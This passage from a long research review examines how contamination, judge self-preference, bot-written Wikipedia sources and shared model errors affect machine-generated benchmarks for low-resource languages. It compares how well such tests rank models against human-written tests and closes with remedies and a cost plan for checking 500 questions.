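Developers who own both the training data and the test can look for overlaps directly, but they have to check all the data. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, trained models to reason in Greek and found that 175 of their 450 logic questions shared a run of 13 words with the training data. The test questions and the matching training data had come from the same pool, which their overlap-checking script had skipped because they assumed the pool was used only for testing. Removing the overlapping questions changed the models'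 scores by 0.7 to 22.2 points. Such uneven changes can alter a ranking, though the scores may have changed partly because the remaining questions were harder or easier.

Small languages may be more vulnerable to this problem. Ingimundarson and colleagues argue that where there is little other text, tests have more influence on how developers optimise their models.

### Questions seen in another language

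Translating a test does not remove the contamination. Yao and colleagues also trained their two models on translations of the tests into seven languages, including French, Korean and Spanish, and then tested them in English. The table shows accuracy in per cent, with the lowest and highest results among the seven languages.

| Model and test | Before training | Trained on the English test | Trained on one translation |
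|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-8B, MMLU | 63.8 | 98.0 | 65.3 to 80.6 |
| LLaMA3-8B, ARC | 60.8 | 91.6 | 46.2 to 79.9 |
| LLaMA3-8B, MathQA | 42.0 | 97.8 | 81.7 to 95.1 |
| Qwen1.5-7B, MMLU | 60.1 | 97.9 | 62.0 to 77.5 |
| Qwen1.5-7B, ARC | 64.2 | 97.0 | 52.6 to 84.0 |
| Qwen1.5-7B, MathQA | 39.0 | 95.6 | 77.0 to 90.4 |

The effect was largest on MathQA, perhaps because numbers stay the same in translation. On ARC, half of the 14 results were lower than before training. Yao and colleagues suspect this was because the translations, which LLaMA3-8B had produced itself, were poor. The check based on item order flagged only one of the 42 models trained on translations.

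Another proposed check replaces the wrong options in each question with correct answers to other questions. This should make the test easier, since an answer about photosynthesis is obviously wrong for a question about the French Revolution. But a model that has memorised the test has learned every option as a correct answer, so its score rises little or falls.

*Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* (Abbas, Shammaa and Awad, 2026) found a smaller effect with more realistic amounts of exposure. Abbas and colleagues trained four small models on English questions mixed with Arabic translations of 0%, 10%, 50% or 100% of the test. English MMLU scores rose steadily with exposure in all four, by 11 points for Mistral-7B and 3 for Qwen3-1.7B. On XQuAD, a reading test, two models improved, one was inconsistent, and Mistral's score collapsed at full exposure. They point out that a reading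 test supplies the text, so having seen the question matters less. However, they had no comparison group trained on Arabic translations of other questions, so some of the MMLU gain may come from extra practice with the format.

Both experiments tested whether exposure to material in another language helps a model in English. A team working on a small language usually has the opposite concern, that a model saw the English original. Abbas and colleagues cite 2025 research by Srivastava and colleagues, in which models recalled memorised English text when prompted in other languages, including some with fewer resources. This is a risk for translated tests such as the Icelandic versions of ARC, whose English originals have been public for years. Questions that a model writes from local articles are less subject to this risk because they usually have no English original.

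Translation tests have a similar problem. FLORES-200 contains the same sentences in about 200 languages, so a model that has seen the English sentences in one language pair has also seen the answers for every other pair that translates into English. *When Flores Bloomz Wrong* (2026) studied Bloomz-7B1, whose documented training data includes FLORES. The model did moderately well even in translation directions it had not seen, mainly because it had memorised text in the target language.

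The size of the advantage also depends on the model. In Kocyigit, Briakou and colleagues' *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation* (2025), training on both the source texts and the reference translations of a translation test raised scores by up to 30 points on BLEU, a measure of word overlap that runs from 0 to 100. The effect was 2.5 times larger for a model with 8 billion parameters than for one with 1 billion. Training on only the source texts or only the translations had smaller and less consistent effects.

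### Models trained on the generator's output

Developers of models for small languages often train them on text written by a larger model. If the larger model also writes, translates or grades the test, the new model may have an advantage even if it has never seen the questions.

Kirouane and Petrocheilos came across this when they tested their Greek models on mathematics. People had translated 250 of the problems, and a commercial model had translated another 1,095. The same model had written the mathematical reasoning in the training data. The table compares the original model with three versions trained on different mixtures of Greek data.

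| Model | Human-translated problems | Machine-translated problems |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.6% | 90.7% |
| Trained on a subset of the reasoning data | 94.0% | 95.1% |
| Trained on all of the reasoning data | 93.6% | 95.3% |
| Trained on reasoning, then on general instructions as well | 87.6% | 90.4% |

The original model did about five points worse on the machine-translated problems, while all three trained versions did slightly better on them. Kirouane and Petrocheilos conclude that training had adapted the models to one model family's style of Greek. A search for copied text could not detect this adaptation, because the problems were new to the models.

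This explanation is plausible, but there are others. The two columns contain different problems, and the trained models may have become better at reading machine-translated Greek in general. Having a model from another company translate the same 1,095 problems would help separate these explanations. Still, the 250 human translations prevented a wrong conclusion. With the machine-translated problems included, training appeared to raise the original model's score by 0.6 points, but on the human-translated problems the original model scored 1.1 points higher than the trained one.

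The judge can also introduce a related bias. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 English prompts. They trained a separate copy of a smaller model, here called a student, on each set of answers. The three large models then judged which of two students answered new questions better.

If $W_{ij}$ is the share of comparisons that student $i$ wins when model $j$ is the judge, the preference leakage score for models $i$ and $j$ is

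$$\text{PLS}(i,j) = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{W_{ii}-A_{ij}}{A_{ij}} + \frac{W_{jj}-A_{ji}}{A_{ji}}\right), \qquad A_{ij} = \frac{W_{ii}+W_{ij}}{2}$$

Suppose each judge picks its own student 62% of the time and the other's 38% of the time. The average for each student is 50%, and 62 is 24% higher than 50, so the score is 24%. This is close to what Li and colleagues measured for GPT-4o and Gemini with Mistral-7B students. They then changed how closely the judges were related to the generators:

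| Relation between judge and generator | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Generator trained on the judge's output | 19.3% and 22.3% |
| Same company and series, such as GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o | 8.9% |
| Same company but an older series, such as GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o | 2.8% |

The bias therefore doesn't require the judge and generator to be the same model. It grew with the share of the generator's text in the training data, with no safe threshold. The bias disappeared when the students saw a few of the generator's answers in the prompt without being trained on them.

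The measure shows only that two judges disagree in a particular way, so one biased judge is enough to produce a high score. The score for the GPT-4o and Llama pair was close to zero (−0.1% with Mistral students and 1.7% with Qwen students), and every high score in the main experiment involved Gemini. Gemini may have been unusually biased, or GPT-4o and Llama may favor similar answers.

The judges were no better than chance at recognising their own students' replies, so the bias probably came from something subtler than recognising authorship. When another model rewrote the replies to remove their style, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. The bias was weakest for questions with a definite answer, such as mathematics. Short factual questions with reference answers should therefore be less prone to it than open chat questions, but Li and colleagues did not test low-resource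 languages, where judges are often less accurate.

### Articles that machines wrote

Questions based on Wikipedia may not come from text written by people who know the language, because bots wrote most of the articles in some editions. *How Good is Your Wikipedia?* (2024) cites estimates that bots wrote 99% of the articles in Cebuano, a major language of the Philippines, 90% in Waray and 68% in Swedish. These estimates come from account records and other metadata, so they do not measure the quality of the writing. A bot that fills in a well-written template can produce correct sentences, but it repeats them across thousands of articles.

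MultiWikiQA has the full 5,000 items in Cebuano, and its scores may reflect this repetition. Smart trained two small models on some of the items in each language and tested them on others. Both reached an F1 of about 45 in Cebuano, compared with 28 and 31 in English. If many articles follow one template, a small model can learn where the answer usually appears without understanding much Cebuano. The larger models, which saw only two examples, did worse in Cebuano than in English. Removing near-identical articles before generating questions would probably help, since *How Good is Your Wikipedia?* reports that this step removes much of the content in the editions with the most bot-written articles.

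Greenlandic has a different problem: its Wikipedia had so few usable articles that MultiWikiQA contains only 529 Greenlandic items. Wikipedia's language committee later agreed to close the edition. According to the committee's comment in Meta-Wiki's *Closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia*, only one or two Greenlanders had contributed in two decades, most articles were short or unintelligible, and machine translation had often produced nonsense.

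It isn't certain how much of this nonsense is in MultiWikiQA. MIT Technology Review's *How AI and Wikipedia have sent vulnerable languages into a doom spiral* (2025) reports that the edition's manager, Kenneth Wehr, deleted almost everything when he took over four years earlier. Smart used a copy from about two years after that, so the worst articles may already have been gone. A Greenlandic speaker could check by reading the articles behind a sample of the 529 items.

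Other Wikipedia editions have similar problems. Volunteers working on four African languages told MIT Technology Review that 40% to 60% of the articles in their editions were uncorrected machine translations. *Convergence in Science, Divergence in Religion* (2026) checked 889 articles for signs of bots or Wikipedia's own translation tool and flagged 13.3% of them. The share was 41.5% in Swahili and no more than 7% in most European languages. This method counts translations that a person has carefully corrected, but misses text that someone pasted from another translation program.

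A generator given a badly translated article may still write a fluent question and copy an answer from the text. The item then tests whether a model can read bad machine translation, and may favour models trained on similar text. The reviews of MultiWikiQA would not have caught this. Smart's volunteers rated only the questions, and Ingimundarson and colleagues checked the answers against the articles but did not assess the articles themselves.

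### Human-written tests are not a clean baseline

Researchers often judge a model-written test by comparing it with a human-written one, but models may have seen the human-written test too. In their study of self-bias, Yuan and colleagues noticed that some models did relatively badly on most of the model-written tests, including those written by other models. This could mean the model-written tests were unfair to them, or their scores on the human-written tests were too high.

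To find out, they used ConStat, which predicts a model's score on the human-written test from the scores of several models on the model-written tests, and treats a much higher actual score as a sign of contamination. It flagged DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-32B and QwQ-32B on MATH, and those two plus GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash on MMLU-Pro. Four of the seven generators may therefore have had an unfair advantage on the human-written MMLU-Pro test.

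This evidence is somewhat circular, because the method assumes that the model-written tests are a fair standard. Both models that the method flagged on MATH specialise in long reasoning, so they may be better at hard competition problems than at the easier questions that models write. That would look the same as contamination. New competition problems that no model could have seen would be a better standard.

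### Using newer documents

Test writers can avoid familiar source texts by using documents published after the tested models' training data ends. The tested models cannot have memorised these documents, and the generator is unlikely to have memorised an old test question about them. This works for reading tests but makes little sense for closed-book tests, because a model without web search has no information about later events.

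Using newer documents doesn't remove every kind of contamination. A model trained on the generator's output may still have learned its wording, and a local report may repeat an English news story about older events. Recent text in a small language is also more likely than older text to be machine-translated, because anyone can now do this in seconds.

The bigger obstacle is that small languages produce few new documents. Greenlandic Wikipedia hardly grew in its last five years, and Faroese Wikipedia had only 1,675 articles long enough for FoQA. News is more plentiful, but so few of the Icelandic news questions passed both the generator's filter and the native speaker's review that 500 questions would require almost 7,000 new articles. A general reading test could accept many more questions because they wouldn't have to be about local culture, but the team would still need new articles and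 someone to check the questions each time it tested a model with more recent training data.

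## Do model-written tests rank models as human-written tests do?

Many of the problems with model-written tests matter less if the tests still put models in the right order. A developer choosing between two models can tolerate scores that are too high or too low if the error is about the same for both. In English, model-written tests often rank models much as human-written tests or human voters do, though the agreement is weaker when the models are close in ability. There is little evidence from low-resource languages.

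### Comparing two rankings

Suppose four models take a human-written test and a model-written test on the same subject.

| Model | Human-written test | Model-written test |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 95 |
| B | 70 | 93 |
| C | 60 | 90 |
| D | 40 | 75 |

The scores are far apart, but the order is the same. Spearman's rank correlation measures only the agreement in order. If $d$ is the difference between a model's two ranks and $n$ is the number of models, then

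$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Here every difference is 0, so the rank correlation is 1. If B and C swapped places on the second test, the correlation would be 1 − 12/60, or 0.8. If the second test ranked the models in the opposite order, it would be −1.

Pearson's correlation uses the scores themselves and measures how closely they follow a straight line when plotted against each other. In the example it is 0.96, even though scores on the model-written test are 15 to 35 points higher. A high value on either measure therefore doesn't mean that the scores match.

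A simpler measure is pairwise accuracy, the share of model pairs that both tests rank in the same order. Four models form six pairs, so if the tests disagree on only one pair, pairwise accuracy is 83%. Random guessing would give 50% on average.

Model-written tests can rank models in the same order as human-written tests because many of their faults, such as easy questions, affect all models alike. The order changes when a fault helps some models more than others, as mistakes made by the model that wrote the test do.

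### Where the rankings agree

*YourBench* (Shashidhar, Fourier and colleagues, 2025) recreated seven subjects of MMLU, including astronomy and anatomy, from a few Wikipedia pages each. The program wrote the multiple-choice questions for less than $15 in total, without human annotation. The new questions were harder than the originals, but models' average scores put them in the same order on both versions (a rank correlation of 1.00). Seven models can finish in 5,040 different orders, so this match is very unlikely to be luck. However, the team tested eight models and calculated the correlation from only seven data points, so one model may be missing.

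Across all 56 combinations of model and subject, the rank correlation was only 0.30. The correlation could have fallen even if the models kept the same order within each subject. If the new astronomy questions were unusually hard, for example, every model's astronomy score would drop. Still, the result gives little support for using such a test to find the best model in a single subject.

Majurski and Matuszek (2025), in *Grounding Generative Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora*, ran a broader comparison in English. They took 100 passages from each of 12 existing question sets and had models write new questions about them. Then they tested 13 models on the old and new questions without showing them the passages. When they mixed multiple-choice questions written by five models, the rank correlation between results on the old and new questions was 0.91. The Pearson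 correlation between scores was lower, at 0.74, partly because they calculated it from scores on each question set, which vary more than averages.

The choice of generator and question format made a big difference to the rank correlation:

| Generator | Multiple choice | Open questions |
|---|---|---|
| Five models combined | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.88 | 0.85 |
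| GPT-4.1 | 0.80 | 0.43 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.75 | 0.46 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.25 | 0.42 |

GPT-4.1-mini wrote such easy multiple-choice questions that every model scored close to 100%. Its questions were also very long, and Majurski and Matuszek suspect that the extra detail helped the tested models find the answer. Llama-4-Maverick's high score should be treated with some caution because the model also rewrote most of the human-written questions to make sense without the passage. This could have made the two sets of questions more alike, although using other models for the rewriting changed the results very little.

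Pombal and colleagues compared their tests' rankings of models with rankings from human votes rather than from a human-written test. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 500 open-ended questions in each language and graded the replies. The human rankings came from Chatbot Arena, a website where people ask their own questions and vote for the better of two replies. The table gives pairwise accuracy against those rankings.

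| Language | Models | Model-written test | Average of standard tests | Questions taken from the Arena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 22 | 85.7% | 82.7% | 90.5% |
| Chinese | 22 | 83.5% | 82.7% | 90.0% |
| French | 12 | 84.8% | 75.8% | 83.3% |
| Korean | 13 | 84.6% | 79.5% | 92.3% |

These are good results for a test that cost about $5 in English. The lead over standard tests is less certain, because it depends on how one combines the standard tests. Averaging models' ranks instead of their scores raised the standard tests to 88.7% in English and 85.3% in Chinese, above the model-written tests.

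The English result also comes largely from easy comparisons, since the 22 models range from 1 billion to more than 70 billion parameters. Among the 11 models that voters ranked highest, the published rankings agree on 41 of 55 pairs (75%). Among the top eight, they agree on only 15 of 28, hardly better than guessing. Almost half of the disagreements in the top eight involve Llama-3.1-70B, which came second in the votes and ninth on the test. The votes may not separate the best models reliably either, but a developer choosing between them would learn little from this test.

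Sordo and colleagues compared scores rather than rankings. On average, scores on the final STELLAR-E tests were 5.7% higher than on the human-made Mintaka set. The percentage refers to the judge's ten-point scale, so the difference is a little under 0.6 points, but it varied a lot:

| Tested model and language | Mintaka | Generated test |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, English | 8.17 | 8.74 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, Italian | 8.00 | 8.58 |
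| Llama 2 13B, English | 5.69 | 6.78 |
| Llama 2 13B, Italian | 4.28 | 4.35 |

Gemini's lead over Llama shrank from 2.5 to 2.0 points in English but grew from 3.7 to 4.2 in Italian. Gemini came first on both tests, as it would on almost any test, because Llama 2 is a much weaker model from two years earlier. A comparison of only two models, so far apart in ability, provides almost no evidence about whether the tests rank models the same way.

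### What easier questions hide

The two reading comprehension sets that Gill and colleagues recreated with GPT-4-turbo gave different results. On DROP, the five tested models ranked in the same order on the human-written and model-written questions, for a rank correlation of 1. On CondaQA, the models' accuracy scores give a rank correlation of −0.3. GPT-4o moved from last place to first, while Llama-3.3-70B dropped from first to third.

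Some of this reversal may be chance. The scores on human-written questions are consistent with a set of about 116 questions, which gives each score a standard error of around four points, and three of the five models were within three points of one another. But the order also changed on another measure. CondaQA groups each question with edited versions of its passage, and a model gets credit for a group only if it answers every version correctly. Llama came first on the human-written groups with 51.2% and last on the model-written ones with 36.4%. The number of groups is also small, so the exact positions are uncertain.

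Validity checks would not have revealed the problem. One of the researchers judged 73% of a sample of generated CondaQA questions and 89% of the DROP questions valid, and the team removed invalid ones before testing models. Separately, 16 language technology researchers accepted the generated questions slightly more often than the human ones. Gill and colleagues suggest that the model followed the guidelines more closely but wrote simpler questions, while people interpreted the guidelines more freely and added flourishes that made the task harder. The detailed prompts that made the generated questions valid may also have made them easier.

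Easy questions make it harder to separate strong models, because strong models all get them right. Suppose one model answers 70% of hard questions correctly and another answers 60%, and their mistakes are independent. On a test of 500 hard questions, the weaker model would tie or win less than 0.1% of the time. If 400 of the 500 questions were instead so easy that both models got them all right, their expected scores would be 94% and 92%, and the weaker model would tie or win about 8% of the time. A third model that got only half of the easy questions right would still come last, so the test could have a high rank correlation across a wide range of models but be a poor way to choose between the best two.

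Model-written questions aren't always easier than human-written ones. Models scored lower on the MMLU versions in YourBench than on the original MMLU, but some of that drop may come from invalid questions rather than harder ones. In a different set of questions from the same program, human annotators judged about 85% valid.

### Hard questions and faulty questions

The Icelandic set WikiQA-IS is difficult for models, partly because they have to answer without the source articles. Arnardóttir and colleagues tested 30 models on its 2,000 questions. For 761 questions (38%), no model gave an answer that the judge rated "excellent". For 488 of those, no model gave an answer rated "fair" or better.

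The 488 questions don't affect how these models rank, since every model scores zero on them. Removing them would multiply every score by about 1.3, raising Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 44.7 to about 59. The questions therefore matter much more for measuring how much a model knows about Iceland.

When every model fails a question, the question may be obscure or its reference answer may be wrong. Arnardóttir and colleagues treat the 488 as hard, and the difference between question types gives this some support. About 35% of the questions about people were answered correctly by none of the models, compared with 17% of those about objects. They attribute this to the names being rare in training data. But a generator may also be more likely to make mistakes about people, for example by confusing relatives with similar names. The native speaker's review makes faults less likely but doesn't rule them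 out.

Several checks would help to separate the two:

- Give the models the source article. If they can now answer, they probably lacked the fact before. If models that read Icelandic well still fail, the question or the reference answer is suspect. A model related to the generator is less useful here because it may misread the article in the same way.
- Compare the wrong answers. If unrelated models agree on an answer that differs from the reference, a person should check the reference. Their agreement doesn't prove it wrong, since models often share mistakes.
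- Compare strong and weak models. A question that weak models answer correctly more often than strong ones may have a wrong reference answer. This can't help with questions that no model answers.
- Have someone who knows the subject answer from the article without seeing the reference answer.

A reviewer could get a first estimate by reading a random 100 of the 488 questions mixed with 100 that some models answered, without knowing which are which. If the reviewer finds faults equally often in both groups, faults probably don't explain why the models failed.

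Even people can find it hard to decide what counts as a fault. When Majurski and Matuszek recreated part of MMLU-Pro from textbooks, the rank correlation with the original was 0.83, and they judged 111 of 120 sampled items correct. One of the items they rejected was about how "the text" describes the protective films on copper and stainless steel, which a model can't answer without the textbook. They also marked the reference answer wrong because it named chromium oxide, where the textbook mentions only an oxide layer. Yet the film on stainless steel does consist largely of chromium oxide, so a model's answer could be chemically correct without matching the textbook.

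### Rankings in low-resource languages

Most of this evidence comes from English, and the rest mainly from other languages with plenty of digital text. Pombal and colleagues also tested translation in 11 language pairs, including English to Icelandic, and their rankings agreed with professional translators' rankings on 79% of pairs of systems. This figure combines all 11 language pairs, so it doesn't show how well the method worked for Icelandic.

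Their Korean results show that a generator's success in English may not carry over, even to a language with far more digital text than Faroese or Bemba. When Llama-3.3-70B wrote the English test, pairwise accuracy ranged from 63% to 78%, depending on the judge. When it wrote the Korean test, accuracy ranged from 31% to 65%, so with some judges it was worse than guessing. (The caption labels these results Chinese, but the figures match the Korean ones.)

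A low-resource language often has no trusted human-written test to compare with, and even an established test can be an unreliable standard. *Estonian Native Large Language Model Benchmark* cites research in which KMMLU, a set of Korean exam questions, had a rank correlation of 0.94 with human rankings of models. Pombal and colleagues, however, found that KMMLU agreed with Arena voters on only 55% of pairs. The two studies used different measures and probably compared different models, but a gap this large suggests that one good result with one group of models is not enough to validate a test.

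*Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages* (2025) reports that models' average scores on Basque tests had a rank correlation above 0.80 with human judgments of their replies. The correlation was especially strong for tests written in Basque rather than translated from English. Scores on English tests had no significant correlation with the human rankings. These results are a good reason to test models in the language itself, but the comparison was not designed to show whether a language model could write the tests.

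Replacing human graders with models can also change a ranking. *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models to a Low-Resource Agglutinative Language* (2026) compared model judges with native speakers of Bashkir, a Turkic language of Russia. When the judges scored each text separately, they ranked YandexGPT-5-Lite-8B above the much older GPT-2 medium on grammar, as native speakers did, but by 0.76 points rather than 1.78. When the judges instead chose the better of two texts, they reversed the native speakers' ranking. The study warns against relying on such pairwise comparisons without controlling for length.

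Ranking models may be easier in low-resource languages because models differ more in quality there, and even a rough test can detect a large difference. Xu and colleagues chose several of these languages for their translation experiments because of the larger differences. But each of the three models came first on its own test, so at least two of the three rankings must have been wrong.

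## What reduces the circularity, and at what cost?

Most remedies for circularity divide the work among several models, so that no single model's tendencies and mistakes determine the result. This works well in English, but the models still share some mistakes, and finding those requires people who know the language. Running a few more models costs little, so in a small language the main requirement is native speakers' time.

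### Combining tests from several models

Yuan and colleagues designed SILENCER to reduce self-bias as well as measure it. A group of generators goes through four steps:

1. Pool the topics. Each model lists attributes of a question, such as its subject or the number of reasoning steps, with possible values for each. Every model then receives all the lists, merges them, drops what doesn't suit the task, and writes questions from random combinations.
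2. Reword the questions. A model picked at random from the group rephrases each question without changing its meaning.
3. Recheck the reference answers. All the models answer each question. The model that wrote it reads their replies, including their reasoning, and settles on a final answer.
4. Weight the tests. Tests that agree more closely with the group's combined result contribute more questions to the final test.

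In the last step, let $x^i$ be the models' relative scores on test $i$ and $\alpha_i$ the weight of that test. All weights start equal, and a program repeats this calculation until they stop changing:

$$\bar{x} = \sum_j \alpha_j x^j, \qquad \alpha_i \propto \max\bigl(0,\ \text{corr}(x^i, \bar{x})\bigr)$$

The program also adds a tiny constant so that no weight is exactly zero. If three tests have correlations of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.6, their weights are 0.375, 0.375 and 0.25, and a final test of 400 questions takes 150, 150 and 100 from them.

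Yuan and colleagues tried this on three kinds of English questions, generated by two methods. On average, the correlation between models' scores on the generated and human-written tests rose from 0.655 to 0.833, and self-bias fell from 0.113 to 0.009. The table shows the effect of each step on mathematics tests made with the better method.

| Version of the tests | Self-bias | Correlation with human test |
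|---|---|---|
| Separate tests, unchanged | 0.121 | 0.786 |
| Pooled topics only | 0.118 | 0.789 |
| Rewording only | 0.107 | 0.795 |
| Rechecked answers only | 0.111 | 0.830 |
| All three changes | 0.100 | 0.837 |
| All three, tests combined equally | 0.022 | 0.922 |
| All three, tests combined by weight | 0.014 | 0.939 |

Combining the tests made the biggest difference. Among the changes to individual questions, rechecking the answers helped most. A team could probably get much of the benefit by taking equal numbers of questions from several models, although Yuan and colleagues don't report a result for combining the unchanged tests.

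The fall in self-bias overstates the improvement, because part of it results from how self-bias is calculated. When several generators share one test, an advantage for one is partly a disadvantage for another. If the reference group consisted only of those generators, their average self-bias would always be zero. Yuan and colleagues reduced this problem by adding nine other reference models, but the higher correlation with human tests is still better evidence than the fall in self-bias.

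SILENCER uses about 30% more tokens (the units of text that developers charge for), a minor expense for a test of a few hundred questions. Finding enough generators may be harder. The correlation on mathematics reached 0.955 with seven generators and 0.912 with three. With three, giving the tests equal weight did almost as well (0.909), so a team with only three generators can skip the weighting. Even three may be hard to find for Bemba and Aymara, since the open models Xu and colleagues tried could not write usable tests.

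### When all the models make the same mistake

Rechecking corrected few of the wrong reference answers. According to o3-mini, 87.7% of the reference answers were right before this step and 89.2% afterwards, so about one in nine was still wrong. Low self-bias doesn't rule out such errors. Suppose all the generators give the same wrong answer to 12 of 100 questions. Rechecking then confirms the 12 mistakes, and every generator gets the same 12 undeserved points. Their measured self-bias is therefore zero, but a newer model that gives the right answers loses 12 points. Weighting can make this worse, because a test with the right answers would agree less with the others and contribute fewer questions.

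Evidence from other tasks suggests that this is a serious problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, so the vote rejected a correct answer on about 14% of them. In *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026), three models labelling conversations with a maths tutor agreed more with one another (kappa of 0.76 to 0.78) than with people (0.52 to 0.60).

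Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, estimate how many independent judges a panel is worth. If $n$ judges have an average correlation of $\bar{\rho}$ between their errors, the effective number is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\bar{\rho}}$$

GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from three different companies, and on average they chose the better of two English replies 92% of the time. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. Weaker open models made mistakes that were more independent. Adding five of them to six leading models raised the effective number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8, but the majority vote of all eleven was slightly less accurate than that of the original three (91.5% against 93.3%).

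Model panels are also too lenient. In *Beyond Consensus* (2025), a majority vote of model validators caught only 19.2% of bad outputs. Letting a small minority veto an output raised this to 30.9%, and 95.5% of good outputs still passed. A minority veto therefore seems better than a majority vote for filtering test questions, but most of the bad ones would remain.

It is unclear how much more often models share mistakes in a low-resource language. Xu and colleagues found that different models' Bemba texts resembled one another less than their English texts did, so their mistakes in wording may differ too. Shared factual errors seem more likely. If the only web page about a village gives the wrong founding date, any model that has learned a date for the village probably learned that one. Checking the date with a local person or a better source would help, but adding more models would not.

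### Keeping the least repetitive texts

Xu and colleagues tested a remedy for the narrow, recognisable style of model-written texts in low-resource languages. Each model wrote 200 texts, and a program kept the 50 least similar to that model's other texts, as measured by chrF. The table compares these 50 texts with 50 chosen at random, with scores averaged over translation from Aymara and Bemba into English. As before, a negative number means the model has an advantage on its own test.

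| Role of the model and texts used | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes only, random texts | −0.207 | −0.240 | −0.053 |
| Writes only, least repetitive texts | −0.170 | −0.195 | 0.045 |
| Writes and grades, random texts | −0.342 | −0.256 | −0.616 |
| Writes and grades, least repetitive texts | −0.250 | −0.265 | −0.600 |

Compared with a random sample of texts, the filter helped a little when the models only wrote the test. When they also graded it, only Gemini's bias fell clearly. Xu and colleagues report a significant improvement for Claude as well, but not for GPT-4.1, when they compare the least repetitive texts with the most repetitive ones. The random sample is the fairer comparison because a team that didn't use the filter would use ordinary texts.

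Generating four times as many texts adds little expense if speakers read only those that pass the filter. But a garbled text, or one full of foreign words, also looks unlike the rest, so the filter could select for mistakes in a language that the generator writes badly. It would be worth having a speaker compare a few kept texts with a few discarded ones.

### Separating the roles

The simplest remedy is to leave the generator and any related models out of the ranking. This takes no extra work, but it may exclude the models that handle the language best. It also depends on knowing which models are related, and developers don't always disclose whose output they trained on. A team that has to rank the generators can have three models each write a test, then compare each pair on the test the third wrote, though speakers would then have three tests to check.

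Using a judge from another family prevents a model from grading its own answers, but it does much less to reduce shared mistakes. Hossain and colleagues found that the errors of leading judges from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42, close to the 0.40 between Gemini models. An unrelated judge may also judge poorly. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) reports particularly low agreement on translation errors for language pairs without English, most of them low-resource, and people disagreed about these too.

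Rotating the judges spreads the risk without adding to the cost, because it requires no more grades than using one judge. In *CyclicJudge*, Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026) had five models take turns grading. On an English chat test with five grades per question, a single judge chose a different winner from the full panel in 51% of trials, and rotation reduced this to 20%. Rotation dilutes self-preference but does not remove it. If one of five judges overrates its own replies by a full point, that model's average is still 0.2 points too high, and any bias that all five share remains in full.

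Reading tests such as FoQA don't need a judge, because a program can score answers copied from the article. Some copied answers are still bad, and Simonsen and colleagues trace some of these to ungrammatical text in Faroese Wikipedia.

Longer answers are harder to score without a judge. *A Judge-free LLM Open-ended Generation Benchmark Based on the Distributional Hypothesis* (Imajo, Hirano and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to do it, tested on 50 Japanese questions. Three models each wrote a million answers to every question, and filters reduced these to 1,000 per question. A program then scored replies by how common their character sequences were in that collection and whether they contained required terms. The scores had a correlation of 0.99 with GPT-4o's grades. Scores based on different models' reference answers had correlations of more than 0.999 with one another, though a correlation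 across many models could still hide a small advantage for one of them. The method also needs models that write the language well. In the later Khmer version, only about half of the answers from the better generator were valid, even after filtering.

Another option is to give the generator less freedom. For *SOMA* (2026), a test about video, Gemini 2.5 Flash only filled in fixed question templates, and the answers came from human annotations. This protects the answers well, but in a language with many word endings, a speaker would have to write several versions of each template.

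Some checks measure the remaining bias instead of reducing it. *MentalBench* (2026) used three models to write questions and reports each model's score on each set. GPT-5.1 scored 35.5% on its own questions, 36.7% on Gemini 2.5 Pro's and 36.0% on Qwen3-235B's. All three models scored highest on Gemini's questions, which suggests that these were slightly easier rather than that any model had an advantage on its own questions.

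A team can also publish separate scores for the questions people corrected and those they left unchanged. This requires only an extra label in the file, but the two groups may differ in difficulty. A better comparison tests both the generator and unrelated models on the same questions before and after correction. There may still be too few corrected questions for firm conclusions. On FoQA's 241 corrected questions, a score of 55% has a standard error of about three percentage points.

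### Choosing a generator without a human test

*RoSE* (Cegin, Pecher and colleagues, 2025) proposes a round-robin method for choosing the best generator of training data in a given language. Each candidate generator writes labelled sentences. The method trains a small classifier on each candidate's sentences, tests it on the sentences from all the others, and selects the candidate whose classifier has the highest average score.

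Cegin and colleagues tested this method with six open models on three tasks in 11 languages, including Welsh and Azerbaijani. The method picked the best generator in 20 of the 33 combinations of task and language, while always choosing the largest model would have been right in 12. Classifiers trained on data from the generators it picked scored only 0.76 points lower on human-labelled data than those trained on data from the best generators. But the generators were given ten human examples per label, and without these, three simpler methods did better.

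RoSE is less suitable for choosing which model writes a test. It gives higher scores to data that resembles other models' output, so a mistake they all make would not lower the score. It also requires training ten classifiers per candidate for each task. A speaker of the language could check the questions more directly by reading 50 from each of six candidates, which would take ten hours at two minutes a question.

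### A plan for 500 questions

Suppose a team wants 500 valid questions for a reading test, and 43% of its generated items are correct without repair, as with GPT-4-turbo in Faroese. If speakers discard every faulty item, they must check about 1,170 items. The table is based on guesses that checking an item against its text takes two minutes, repairing a question takes one more, and writing a question by hand takes six. A team should replace these times with its own after a short trial.

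| Method | Items to check | Speakers' time |
|---|---|---|
| Discard every faulty item | 1,170 | 39 hours |
| Repair half of the faulty questions | 725 | 27 hours |
| Write every question by hand | none | 50 hours |

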